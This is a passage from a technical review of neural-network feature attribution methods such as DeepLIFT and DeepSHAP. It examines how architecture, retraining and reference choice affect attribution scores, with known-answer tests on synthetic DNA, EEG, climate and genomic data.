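Three of the six models were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks made only of fully connected layers. Averaged over 20 runs, DeepLIFT assigned much of the credit to the destination country in the two small MLPs, which had a single hidden layer of two or eight units. In the third, which had three layers of 64 units, it assigned more to the shipment's quantity, price, weight and value. Mean accuracies were similar, between 83.3% and 85.0%. One odd run can't easily explain a difference between these averages, so size and depth probably changed what the networks learned.

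### Training the same architecture again

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) kept each architecture fixed and changed the seed, the training data order or the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). They used images of handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and computed attributions with SHAP and integrated gradients. They don't name the SHAP variant, but they describe it as model-agnostic, which DeepSHAP is not.

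They measured agreement in an unusual way. For each pair of networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which of the two a set of attributions had come from. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the pair is

$$1 - 2\,|M - 0.5| .$$

A classifier that can only guess gives a consistency of 1, and one that is always right gives 0.

| Model | Data | Consistency, SHAP | Consistency, integrated gradients |
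|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Digits | 0.07 | |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 0.07 | 0 |
| 18-layer residual network | Digits | 0 | |
| 121-layer DenseNet | X-rays | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Support vector machine | Digits | 0.94 | |

The residual network's accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of 99.4%. The support vector machine is an older kind of model whose training depends much less on chance.

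These figures are less alarming than they look because the measure is extremely sensitive. If one network always gives a certain pixel an attribution 0.01 higher than the other, a classifier can separate the two perfectly, so the consistency is 0 even though the rank correlation may be close to 1. Watson and colleagues showed that retraining detectably changes attributions, but not that the attributions of retrained networks are unrelated. They also found no real link between consistency and a network's size or depth, but most of their digit networks scored so close to zero that a link would have been hard to detect.

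Attributions from retrained models can look much more stable when compared by rank correlation. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.909 between the SHAP rankings of MLPs retrained on elite football data, and 0.990 for random forests.

Seed variation depends a lot on whether the data contain features that can stand in for each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines SHAP rankings from 50 models of a breast cancer data set. Two measures of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the ranking flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Mean radius and mean perimeter, which have a correlation of 0.99, flipped 28% of the time. Because seed variation differs between data sets, and even between pairs of features in one data set, anyone comparing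 architectures has to measure it on the same task.

### Comparisons with DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, conclude that SHAP rankings are sensitive to both architecture and initial weights. Multi-omics data combine measurements of several kinds of molecule from the same samples. They compute SHAP values with the SHAP library's DeepExplainer program, which they describe as a modified version of Shrikumar and colleagues' method. This is DeepSHAP, so their results depend on DeepLIFT's rules. Those rules cover the hidden layers of their networks, which contain only weighted sums and ReLUs.

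Claborne and colleagues used networks that have a separate branch for each kind of molecule and then merge the branches. Their main experiment used 60 samples of human lung cells, some infected with influenza, with measurements of 138 metabolites and 4,896 proteins. They added up to 4,000 noise features to the metabolites and trained ten networks for each setting. They then compared the rankings of the real features with and without the noise, using a weighted form of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of features are in the same order. The weighting makes the top of the list count for more.

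Layer size affected the stability of the rankings, but not in a consistent direction. When the protein branch started with layers of 128 units, the rankings drifted as the noise increased. They were more stable if the researchers enlarged the metabolite branch and shrank the protein branch to match the new inputs. When the protein branch started with 512 units, the rankings were more stable if the researchers left the sizes unchanged.

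This test doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the data changed along with the layers. The resized networks in the 128-unit version also became less accurate, so some comparisons are between networks of unequal quality.

When networks were retrained with different seeds, even biomolecules with the best average ranks sometimes fell to the middle of the list, and some that looked important in one run ranked below the median in another. With 60 samples and thousands of features, a network can fit the data in many ways, so large variation between seeds is unsurprising.

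Claborne and colleagues also name the way of merging the branches, by averaging or concatenation, as a source of variation in the rankings, but their experiments don't show this. They tested the two schemes only on how well the selected features worked in classification and clustering, and they state in their methods section that they did not measure feature consistency in those tests.

Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022), in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, used DeepLIFT itself, as implemented in Captum. They trained networks on 27,417 samples to recognise 82 normal and cancerous tissues and cell types from the activity of 19,241 genes. The networks were either MLPs with one hidden layer of 128 units or convolutional networks with three convolutional layers. For the convolutional networks, they arranged the genes in a square grid,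 like the pixels of an image. Median accuracy was 97.8% for the MLPs and 97.2% for the convolutional networks.

Scores from single networks were poorly reproducible, so Zhao and colleagues averaged them over repeated passes and several trained networks. For most attribution methods on MLPs, two such averages then shared more than 90 of their top 100 genes. The averages for convolutional networks also became highly reproducible, but their top 100 genes did not overlap with those from the MLPs. Two random lists of 100 from 19,241 genes would share about half a gene on average, so the overlap between architectures was no greater than expected by chance.

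The effect of architecture is almost as large as it could be, but the design has weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues chose the reference that gave the most reproducible scores for each architecture, which was all zeros for the convolutional networks and randomly generated gene activity for the MLPs. An inactive gene therefore always received an attribution of zero in a convolutional network but could receive a large one in an MLP.

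They also left dropout on while computing the attributions. DeepLIFT normally gives the same scores every time for a given network, input and reference, but with dropout on, each pass uses a slightly different network. If dropout switches off different units for the input and the reference, some of the difference that DeepLIFT divides among the genes comes from dropout.

The convolutional networks' top 100 genes after averaging over models did not overlap with their top genes before averaging, whereas the two lists were highly consistent for MLPs. The average is therefore a poor summary of what any one convolutional network relied on, which may partly explain the complete lack of overlap between architectures.

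But the mismatch of references can't fully explain the split between architectures, because gradient times input uses no reference and its lists showed the same split. On the averaged networks of each architecture, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed a group with similar top genes. Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so the MLPs and the convolutional networks must have learned different functions. DeepLIFT's sensitivity to wiring may have added to the difference, but these results can be explained without it.

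Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison among the convolutional networks alone, keeping the layers the same and changing only the order of the genes in the grid. This barely affected accuracy, but it markedly reduced the agreement between networks, especially on the top 100 genes. The order determines which genes enter the same convolution, so changing it is much like rewiring the first layer. Because the layer types, attribution method and number of weights stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that connections affect DeepLIFT's scores after retraining.

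### What other attribution methods can add

When integrated gradients or exact Shapley values show that two retrained networks have learned different functions, the networks' DeepLIFT scores will usually differ too, so the direction of such a result carries over to DeepLIFT fairly well.

A rank correlation of 0.6 for integrated gradients does not predict the correlation for DeepLIFT, because DeepLIFT can add differences that come from the wiring, both between architectures and between two runs of one architecture. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients coincide, for restricted architectures, as the input approaches the reference. Outside those conditions, for instance in networks with attention, they advise treating the two as distinct methods. Computing both on the same set of retrained networks would be more informative. If the drop from within-architecture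 to between-architecture agreement were clearly larger for DeepLIFT, the wiring would be the likely reason.

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) applied three methods to models that predict how real an AI-generated image will look to people. One of the three was Grad-CAM, whose results carry over less well to DeepLIFT. Re Depaolini and Hasson took six networks already trained on photographs, froze their weights, and trained a small set of extra layers on top of each network ten times.

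The second method, LIME, hides random parts of an image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. The third, pixel masking, blanks out squares of three sizes around each pixel and records how far the predicted rating falls.

| Method | Average correlation within an architecture | Agreement between architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.78 to 0.99 | Moderate |
| LIME | 0.76 to 0.88 | Low |
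| Pixel masking | Not measured | Near zero, except 0.35 for two closely related networks |

The contrast is weaker evidence for an effect of architecture than it looks, because freezing the networks raised the agreement within each architecture. All ten copies of an architecture had the same convolutional layers, and Grad-CAM builds its picture from the last of these, so only the extra layers could make the pictures differ. Training the whole network from ten different starting points would probably have produced lower agreement.

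For Grad-CAM and LIME, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps for each architecture before comparing architectures, which tends to raise the agreement between them. The agreement still stayed well below the within-architecture level, which suggests that the six networks do draw on different parts of the image. Pixel masking, which took hours per image across all the models, can't be assessed this way because they did not measure how well it agreed between runs of one architecture.

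The models also differed in how well their predictions correlated with human ratings, from 0.50 to 0.63. The two closely related networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, mostly tracked image quality rather than anything specific to authenticity, so their maps ought to differ from the other networks' maps.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

The largest comparison, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), covers 24 data sets and looks only at inputs for which all the models predict the same label. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, their SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement.

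The five models behind this figure are four tree ensembles and a logistic regression, so none is a neural network. The 93,510 comparisons cover ten pairs of models on each of 9,351 explained inputs, and they come from only 72 sets of trained models, three for each data set. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana used one SHAP program for the tree ensembles and another for the logistic regression, so the attribution method was not entirely the same across models.

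The drop of 0.261 also depends on the method. With LIME, on five of the data sets, it was only 0.078.

To rule out chance, Thackshanaramana trained models on the same data with different seeds. Two XGBoost models (a popular kind of tree ensemble) had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, under which it makes essentially no random choices, so changing the seed produces the same model. The result therefore can't be extended to neural networks, where seed variation is not negligible.

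A smaller experiment did include neural networks, all of them MLPs.

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two MLPs agreed with each other only slightly more than an MLP agreed with a tree ensemble, a drop of 0.04 out of a total distance from perfect agreement of 0.49. This understates the effect of model type, because tree ensembles agree with each other more than MLPs do. Measured from 0.63, the average of the MLP and tree figures, the drop is 0.13. By either measure, most of the disagreement already exists between models of the same type. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the low agreement between MLPs fits the account poorly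 and attributes it to the randomness of training.

The experiment did not compare different neural architectures. Its useful result for this question is 0.552, a measure of how much MLPs can vary among themselves.

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem that models of the same class agree better than models of different classes by at least some fixed amount, however much data there is. The theorem assumes that the true relation between features and label contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. It is about trees and linear models, but a remark extends it to any two classes that can represent different functions, including neural networks.

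The proof doesn't support this. In the proof, the attributions of two tree models come to agree because both models approach the same function as the data grow, and Shapley values depend only on the function. The same reasoning applies to a tree ensemble and a neural network that both learn the true function, which implies that their attributions come to agree too. Both kinds of model can represent interactions, so with enough data the gap between them should close.

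The proof is also inconsistent about what the models output, because it needs the label in one step and the raw score in another. The theorem is about models that predict the same yes-or-no label, but for linear models the proof computes the Shapley values of the score $w^\top x + b$. If the output is the label, a tree model and a linear model that always give the same label are the same function, so their Shapley values are equal. If the output is the score, two tree models can give the same labels but different scores, so equal labels no longer guarantee that their Shapley values agree.

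In a linear score, the contribution of one feature never depends on the values of the others, so its attributions can't match those of a score that contains a real interaction. This is a good reason to expect linear models and trees to disagree, but not to expect a permanent gap between two neural architectures that can both represent the interaction.

### Features that another network recognises

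Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used one network to find the important parts of an image, suppressed the rest, and gave the result to other networks to classify. They found the important parts with Grad-CAM and with a version of Soundness Saliency, which looks for a part of the image that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. The networks were a vision transformer and three sizes of EfficientNet, a convolutional architecture, and the images came from a small subset of ImageNet.

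| Network that made the mask | Network that classified | Whole image | Soundness Saliency mask | Grad-CAM mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B7 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 58.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B6 | 75.9% | 73.6% | 55.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B5 | 77.3% | 73.8% | 57.2% |
| Vision transformer | Vision transformer | 89.9% | 88.8% | 58.6% |
| Vision transformer | EfficientNet-B6 | 75.9% | 71.9% | 44.2% |
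| Vision transformer | EfficientNet-B5 | 77.3% | 73.1% | 43.5% |

With Soundness Saliency, the masks lowered the other networks' accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points, even when the masks came from a transformer and the classifier was convolutional. Kadir and colleagues take this as a sign that different architectures learn shared features from the same data.

That may well be true, but it is a weaker finding than agreement between attributions. Suppose one network gives a dog's head an attribution of 3 and its body 1, while another gives the head 1 and the body 3. Their attributions rank the two parts in opposite orders, yet each network may recognise the dog from either part alone, so a mask from either network would pass the test. The test measures whether the part selected by one network is enough for another, and in most photographs many different parts are enough.

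Kadir and colleagues also had no control condition, such as random masks or a centre crop that kept the same amount of the image. Objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, so a crop might have done nearly as well. The results for the transformer's Grad-CAM masks suggest an architectural difference. The transformer kept 65% of its original accuracy on them and the two EfficientNets kept 56% to 58%, whereas all three EfficientNets kept 73% to 75% on EfficientNet-B7's Grad-CAM masks. But the study used only one trained copy of each network, so it is unknown whether a second copy of the same transformer would have done any better than the EfficientNets on the first copy's masks.

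## Tests with a known answer: which architecture's scores are right

If DeepLIFT highlights a dog's head in one network and its body in another, both attributions may be right, because the networks may rely on different features, but both may also be wrong. To find out, researchers need an independent check on the scores. In a known-answer test, they build the data themselves, so they know in advance which features determine the label. With real data, they can change parts of the input and measure how the output responds.

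Most of this evidence comes from tests published between 2017 and 2024 on fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. None of these tests included a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

### Failures of learning and failures of attribution

A low attribution for a planted feature is correct if the network never learned to use that feature, but an error in DeepLIFT's attribution if the network does use it. Ancona and colleagues point out that errors of the model and errors of the attribution method are hard to tell apart, and that people who judge attributions by eye tend to prefer the ones that match their own expectations.

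A network can reach high accuracy without learning every planted feature. Suppose a researcher plants two patterns, A and B, in every positive example and neither in the negative ones. A network can classify perfectly by detecting A alone, and DeepLIFT should then give B a score of zero.

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) ran into this problem with real brain scans in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*. They trained convolutional networks to recognise what people were doing or feeling from functional MRI, which divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. When they blanked out the highest-scoring voxels, accuracy fell to chance sooner with DeepLIFT's scores than with plain gradients. But DeepLIFT's maps matched the brain regions known from other research less well than the gradients did. They attribute this to neighbouring voxels carrying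 much the same information. A network needs only some of them, so a map that describes the network correctly leaves out the rest.

Replacing a planted feature with background and measuring the change in the logit helps to separate the two failures.

| Attribution of the planted feature | Change in the logit after replacing it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The network learned the feature and DeepLIFT reports it |
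| Near zero | Near zero | The network did not learn the feature |
| Near zero | Large | DeepLIFT misreports the network |
| High | Near zero | DeepLIFT misreports the network, or other evidence is enough by itself |

The replacement test can miss a pattern that the network detects. If the network detects both patterns but either is enough to saturate its output, replacing only one changes nothing, so the researcher also has to replace both at once.

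A stricter approach is to build the network so that part of the answer is certain. Rao and colleagues did this with their disconnected classification heads, where any credit for the wrong photographs was an error whatever the network had learned. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Finding the right XAI method* that an exact known answer always requires either a carefully engineered model or perfect knowledge of how the model handles its input. By that standard, planting features in the data gives only an approximate answer.

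### Two motifs in artificial DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues generated random DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to, for GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither. A motif could occur up to three times in one sequence. A single network with two convolutional layers, global average pooling and one fully connected layer learned to tell whether a sequence contained GATA1's motif, whether it contained TAL1's, and whether it contained both.

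The researchers wanted a TAL1 motif to score high for the TAL1 task and low for the GATA1 task. For the task that required both motifs, they wanted each motif to score high, and higher when the other was also present.

With the Rescale rule at every nonlinearity, DeepLIFT sometimes gave a strong TAL1 motif a score of zero or less for the task that required both motifs, even in sequences that contained both. Integrated gradients and gradient times input produced the same error. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected the error in DeepLIFT's scores.

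The cause is probably the same as in the network that computes the minimum of two numbers. Like a minimum, the output for "both present" has to stay low if either motif is missing. Rescale credits only the smaller number in a minimum, so the stronger motif would get no credit.

Rescale's score of zero for the stronger motif may not be an error. The label depends on both planted motifs, but that does not determine how to divide the credit between them. Slightly weakening the stronger motif would not change the minimum, and integrated gradients also gives that motif zero. RevealCancel is clearly better for a biologist who wants to find every motif the network requires, while Rescale is more useful for finding which motif limits the output.

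Rescale worked better in the convolutional layers, however, because using RevealCancel throughout gave noisier scores than using it only in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues judged the noise by eye, from an example sequence and from plots of each motif's score against its strength. They also noticed that RevealCancel's scores fell into tiers. When a sequence has several TAL1 motifs, RevealCancel divides the credit among them, so a low score for one copy does not mean that the network failed to detect it.

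For handwritten digits, the same researchers measured changes in the network's output instead. The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. They subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with the largest differences, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other methods, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the result worse.

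The best rules therefore differed between the two experiments. But so did the task, the network and the way of judging success, so the experiments do not show how much of that difference was due to architecture. To find out, one could train several architectures on the same DNA sequences and try every combination of rules on each.

### How architecture affects the learning of motifs

Architecture also influences how a network detects a motif. *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* describes each convolutional filter as a detector that scans the sequence for a pattern. Max pooling then lets deeper layers detect features across a longer stretch of DNA.

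One network might detect the TAL1 motif CAGATG with a single filter, while another detects CAG and ATG separately and combines them in a deeper layer. The first-layer filters would show the whole motif only in the first network. DeepLIFT scores the input letters, so it can highlight all six in both networks. But the second network has an extra nonlinearity where it combines the two halves, and if that step behaves like a minimum, the Rescale rule may assign most of the score to one half.

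*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* describes another problem, spurious noise in saliency maps, which show plain gradients. The maps for a deep convolutional network trained on synthetic DNA had a lot of this noise at letters in and next to the planted motifs. Many of these letters had gradients that pointed away from the set of valid inputs. The network receives each position as four numbers, one for each possible letter, which always add up to 1. It never trains on inputs that break this rule, so its response to them is arbitrary.

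DeepLIFT's rules imply that a suitable reference removes this problem under Rescale. Adding the same amount to a unit's weights for all four letters at a position, and lowering its bias by that amount, changes the unit's gradients but not its output for any real sequence. If the reference also adds up to 1 at each position, as letter frequencies and shuffled sequences do, the unit's reference activation stays the same too. The four differences between the input and the reference at that position then add up to zero, so the extra weight contributes nothing to the position's total score. With a reference of all zeros, the reference activation does change, so two networks that give the same output for every real sequence could receive different scores.

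### Simulated brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is hard to know exactly where the relevant signal is in real recordings. For *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) therefore simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes. They planted signals that differed in timing, frequency or location, added noise, and trained a network for each of the three tasks. They then compared twelve attribution methods, with an all-zero reference for DeepLIFT.

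For timing and frequency, the score was the share of total attribution that fell within the planted signal. DeepLIFT did best on both, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input. For location, the score came from comparing the attributions with the known pattern across the scalp, because a signal from one point in the brain reaches every electrode. Grad-CAM and the related method ScoreCAM did best, though DeepLIFT still scored well.

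The networks became less accurate as the researchers added noise. Lower decibel values mean a weaker signal relative to the noise.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Location (chance 50%) | Timing (chance 25%) | Frequency (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| −16 dB | 87.8% | 90.2% | 70.1% |
| −23 dB | 71.7% | 73.7% | 42.0% |

At −23 dB, the frequency network was wrong more often than it was right. It may have relied on noise, so even perfectly accurate attributions might give much of the credit to inputs outside the planted signal. Attributions in heavy noise therefore reflect both the network's failure to learn the signal and the attribution method's own errors.

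Even an accurate network can use evidence outside the planted answer. In the timing task, one class had a wave at about 60 milliseconds and another had one at about 900. A network could recognise the early class partly from the lack of a late wave. Any attribution to the quiet period around 900 milliseconds would then count as an error, even though the network used it.

All three tasks used the same convolutional architecture, with six convolutional layers and ReLUs, so the study does not compare architectures. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warn that Grad-CAM's success with location may not carry over to other networks. Many EEG networks combine the electrodes in an early layer, and Grad-CAM cannot distinguish between electrodes after that point, whereas DeepLIFT can.

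### Data with known contributions

Planted motifs and waves show where the credit should go, but not how much each feature should get. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data in which the amounts are known too:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j \, g(X_j) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $g$ sets the shape of each feature's effect, $\beta_j$ sets its strength, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The features do not interact, so if a network learns this function perfectly, the attribution of feature $j$ relative to a reference $x'$ should be

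$$\beta_j \big[g(x_j) - g(x'_j)\big] .$$

This makes it a better yardstick than the task with two motifs, where reasonable people can disagree about how to divide the credit.

Koenen and Wright trained 200 fully connected networks for each setting and calculated the correlation between each feature's attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test examples. DeepLIFT's scores correlated strongly with the true effects when each feature's average value was used as the reference. A zero reference made the scores less accurate for nonlinear effects when the data were not centred on zero. RevealCancel and a version of DeepSHAP that uses it did especially well on binary and categorical features.

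They also varied the strength of the effects, using coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They expected even a good method to do worse on weak effects, because the network has more trouble learning them. A lower correlation at a coefficient of 0.1 therefore doesn't prove that DeepLIFT failed.

In another test, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and Koenen and Wright checked whether those 10 had the largest attributions. DeepLIFT with a single reference did noticeably worse than DeepSHAP, probably because an important feature ranks lower when its value is close to that reference.

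Koenen and Wright conclude that attribution methods disagree mainly because they use different references. For a linear feature with a coefficient of 1 and an average value of 2, the average attribution is 2 if the reference is zero and 0 if the reference is the mean. Both are correct, but the first measures the effect of the feature's whole value, while the second measures only the effect of its deviation from the mean.

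That conclusion does not extend to differences between architectures, because every network consisted of fully connected layers. The correlation also does not detect some errors. It would still be 1 if DeepLIFT gave a feature twice its true contribution in every example. A simple and informative experiment would be to train several architectures on these data and compare the attributions with the formula in both size and rank.

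### Sensitivity-n and recurrent networks

Ancona and colleagues developed a test called sensitivity-n that needs no planted features. An attribution method satisfies it for a given $n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = F(x) - F(x_{S=0}),$$

where $x_{S=0}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. With a reference of zeros, summation-to-delta is the special case in which $S$ contains all the features.

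No method that gives each feature a single number can satisfy this for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly. For example, an output might rise with the sum of two inputs and stay flat once the sum reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both attributions should be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the attributions should also add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

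Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how closely a method meets the condition. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and calculated the correlation between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs and repeated the test on several types of network, using DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule.

| Network | Data | Result |
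|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and convolutional, each with four different activations | Handwritten digits | DeepLIFT generally close to integrated gradients |
| Inception V3, a deep convolutional network | Photographs | All gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT, often wrong about the sign |
| Fully connected, with one hidden layer | Film reviews | Nearly linear network, so all methods agree and do very well |
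| LSTM, a recurrent network | Film reviews | DeepLIFT differs from integrated gradients and gives no meaningful result |

The two film-review networks make the most useful comparison because they used the same data and had the same accuracy, 87.3%. DeepLIFT failed on the LSTM but worked almost perfectly on the other network. The LSTM's gates multiply signals, and this version of DeepLIFT used the ordinary gradient for those products, which breaks summation-to-delta.

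The division of credit among the words must have been wrong as well as the total, because making every attribution too large by the same factor would not change the correlation. A rule for products based on Shapley values, such as DeepSHAP's, would restore the correct total, but this experiment does not show how well it would divide the credit.

DeepLIFT handled different activation functions better than LRP did. LRP failed with the sigmoid and with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, because neither returns 0 for an input of 0. For a sigmoid with an input of 0.01, LRP divides the output of 0.5025 by 0.01 and gets about 50. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT first subtracts the reference output of 0.5, then divides the remaining 0.0025 by 0.01 and gets 0.25, which is close to the sigmoid's slope.

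A weakness of sensitivity-n is that removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ancona and colleagues coded the background of their digits as −1, so setting random pixels to zero covered the images with grey specks. A network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it processes ordinary digits, and two architectures may respond differently to the specks even if they process ordinary digits in the same way.

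### A fully connected and a convolutional climate model

Bommer and colleagues compared an MLP with a network that had a convolutional layer, a max pooling layer and a fully connected layer. They trained both to predict the decade of a temperature map, using maps from 40 climate simulations covering 1920 to 2080. The two networks had similar accuracy.

The study includes DeepSHAP but not DeepLIFT by name. DeepSHAP averages over references, but all 100 reference maps in this study consisted of zeros, so the averaging changes nothing. The scores are in effect DeepLIFT scores with a zero reference, calculated with DeepSHAP's rules.

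Bommer and colleagues measured what they call faithfulness by replacing the grid points with the highest attributions, up to half of the map, and recording how often the predicted decade stayed the same. They compared this rate with the rate for random attributions. If the prediction stayed the same in 40% of cases with a method's attributions and 80% with random ones, the method's skill would be $1 - 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$.

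Faithfulness was broadly similar for the two architectures with most methods, but DeepSHAP did worse on the convolutional network. Its attributions on that network were also less concentrated, and less stable under small changes to the input, than those of most comparable methods. Bommer and colleagues suggest that the convolutional network learned patterns of neighbouring grid points, and that DeepSHAP handles such correlated features poorly.

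Max pooling is another possible cause, because only the convolutional network had it and DeepSHAP needs a special rule for it. Retraining that network with strided convolutions in place of the pooling layer would help to decide between these explanations. The error bars cover variation between maps but not between training runs, so chance differences in training could also have contributed.

Bommer and colleagues also checked whether the attributions highlighted the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a known feature of climate change. Every method scored poorly on both networks, and they acknowledge that they may have chosen the wrong region. This kind of test is weak when nobody knows whether the network uses the expected feature, because a low score could mean that the attributions were wrong or that the network relied on temperatures elsewhere.

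### Networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed comparing a trained network's attributions with those of a network that has the same architecture but random weights. If the two look alike, the attributions depend more on the architecture and the input than on what the network learned. A second test uses a network trained on shuffled labels. According to Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, many methods gave nearly the same explanations after these changes, and only plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

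Later studies of brain data applied both tests to DeepLIFT and reached opposite results. In the EEG study, randomising the weights or the labels greatly changed DeepLIFT's attributions, as it should. In the fMRI study by Thomas and colleagues, DeepLIFT did worse than several other methods. The rankings of other methods also reversed between the two studies.

| Method | Simulated EEG | fMRI |
|---|---|---|
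| DeepLIFT | Passed | Failed |
| Gradient times input | Passed | Failed |
| Plain gradient | Failed | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients | Failed | Passed |
| DeepSHAP | Not tested | Passed |

"Failed" has a weaker meaning in the fMRI column because Thomas and colleagues used DeepLIFT as the baseline for their statistical comparison. A method passed if randomisation changed its attributions clearly more than it changed DeepLIFT's, so DeepLIFT's own attributions could have changed considerably without DeepLIFT passing. The EEG study instead applied fixed limits to the similarity between attributions before and after randomisation.

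The studies also measured similarity differently. The EEG study used a correlation and an index of how similar two images look. Thomas and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much information one map gives about the other, even if the relation is not linear. The choice of measure matters for DeepLIFT because the method multiplies each feature's difference from the reference by a multiplier, so features that differ a lot from the reference tend to get large scores in any network, trained or not.

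For example, suppose four features differ from their reference by 1, 1, 10 and 10. A trained network gives them scores of 1, −1, 10 and −10, and a random one gives them 1, 1, 10 and 10. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0, so DeepLIFT would pass a test based on correlation. But the scores have the same magnitudes in both networks, which mutual information can detect.

DeepSHAP may have done better than DeepLIFT in the fMRI study because of its references. Thomas and colleagues used 50 random brain maps, so DeepSHAP's scores depended less on the input's distance from any single reference. In the climate study, all of DeepSHAP's references were zeros, and plain gradients did better than DeepSHAP on the weight-randomisation test for both the MLP and the convolutional network.

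Random weights also provide a baseline for comparing architectures. For example, the sizes of DeepLIFT's scores might have a correlation of 0.6 between two trained networks with different architectures. If the correlation is 0.5 between untrained versions of the same networks on the same inputs, most of the agreement comes from the inputs and the reference rather than from what the networks learned.

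## Scientific use and the case for trusting scores that agree

Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) write in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that researchers want explanations of a model either to debug and validate it or to learn something new about their field. Attributions can serve both purposes but must meet different requirements for each.

An engineer who wants to know why a flashover model raised a false alarm needs scores faithful to that model. A network with another architecture may not have raised the alarm, or may have raised it for a different reason, so its DeepLIFT scores may rightly differ.

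A neuroscientist may instead treat a score as evidence about the world. If one region gets high scores in a network that recognises a disease from brain scans, the neuroscientist may infer that the disease affects that region. That inference requires more than faithful scores, because the network's reliance on the region could be an accident of training. Rahman and colleagues point out that a linear model such as logistic regression always reaches the same solution on the same data, while a deep network may reach different ones. When equally accurate networks rely on different features, the data do not determine which features matter, and the scores from any one network are weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues' two kinds of tissue classifier were almost equally accurate but shared none of their top 100 genes, which a biologist who had trained only one kind would not have discovered.

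### Where proteins bind to DNA

Transcription factors are proteins that control genes by binding to DNA. A bound protein shields the DNA beneath it from Tn5, an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA. This leaves a gap in the pattern of cuts, called a footprint. In *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, Hu, Horlbeck and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network, seq2PRINT, to predict footprints of different sizes from DNA sequence alone. They used DeepLIFT to identify the DNA letters that contributed to each prediction.

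DeepLIFT explains a single number, so the predicted footprint scores were added up, either over a whole region or over one footprint. In one region, the attributions for some footprints highlighted the motif directly underneath, while those for a larger footprint highlighted nearby motifs for two proteins, NRF1 and NFYB. The larger footprint was probably a nucleosome, a spool of protein that DNA wraps around, so the model's attributions suggest which proteins help to position it in cells.

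Hu and colleagues also trained a second model to predict from the attributions where each protein binds. They checked these predictions against ChIP–seq, an experiment that locates a chosen protein on the DNA. Among the top 10% of candidate sites, the predictions were more precise than those of earlier methods, including one based on attributions from another neural network, ChromBPNet.

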